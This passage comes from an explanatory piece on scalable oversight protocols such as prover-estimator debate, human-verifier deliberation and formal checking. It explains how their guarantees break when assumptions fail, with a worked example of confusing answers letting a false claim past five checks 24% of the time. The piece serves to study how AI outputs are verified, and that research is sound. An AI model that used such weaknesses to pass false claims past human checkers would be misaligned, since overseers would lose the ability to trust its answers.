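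| Prover-estimator debate | The prover answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium | Provers in a given class, against an estimator with more computing power | An assumption that the problem has a stable argument the prover can answer for |
| Deliberation with a human verifier | The person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ | All | Known limits on false passes and human errors |

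The assumptions also cause different errors when they fail. A true answer may be lost if an argument in a debate is unstable, while false claims get through if a person is less reliable than assumed. Suppose the five checks in the earlier example rely on c = 0.98, but the model's answers are so confusing that c is actually 0.5. A false claim could then pass each check with 75% probability and all five with 24% probability, far above the 5% target.

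Assumptions about the provers' relative strength are hard to test. Researchers can measure how often their adversarial prover succeeds, but they would need a stronger prover to find out what it missed. Checkability training has the same problem.

A formal checker avoids this problem but only works for questions that someone can state precisely, and if the statement is wrong, the model proves the wrong thing. Hammond and Adam-Day would like to see learned protocols combined with other sources of assurance, such as access to the prover's internal workings. They note that one existing method with such access gives stronger guarantees than theirs but doesn't yet scale to tasks like their code experiment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters in a single debate supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step ruins the argument, and use the prover-estimator protocol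 for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.
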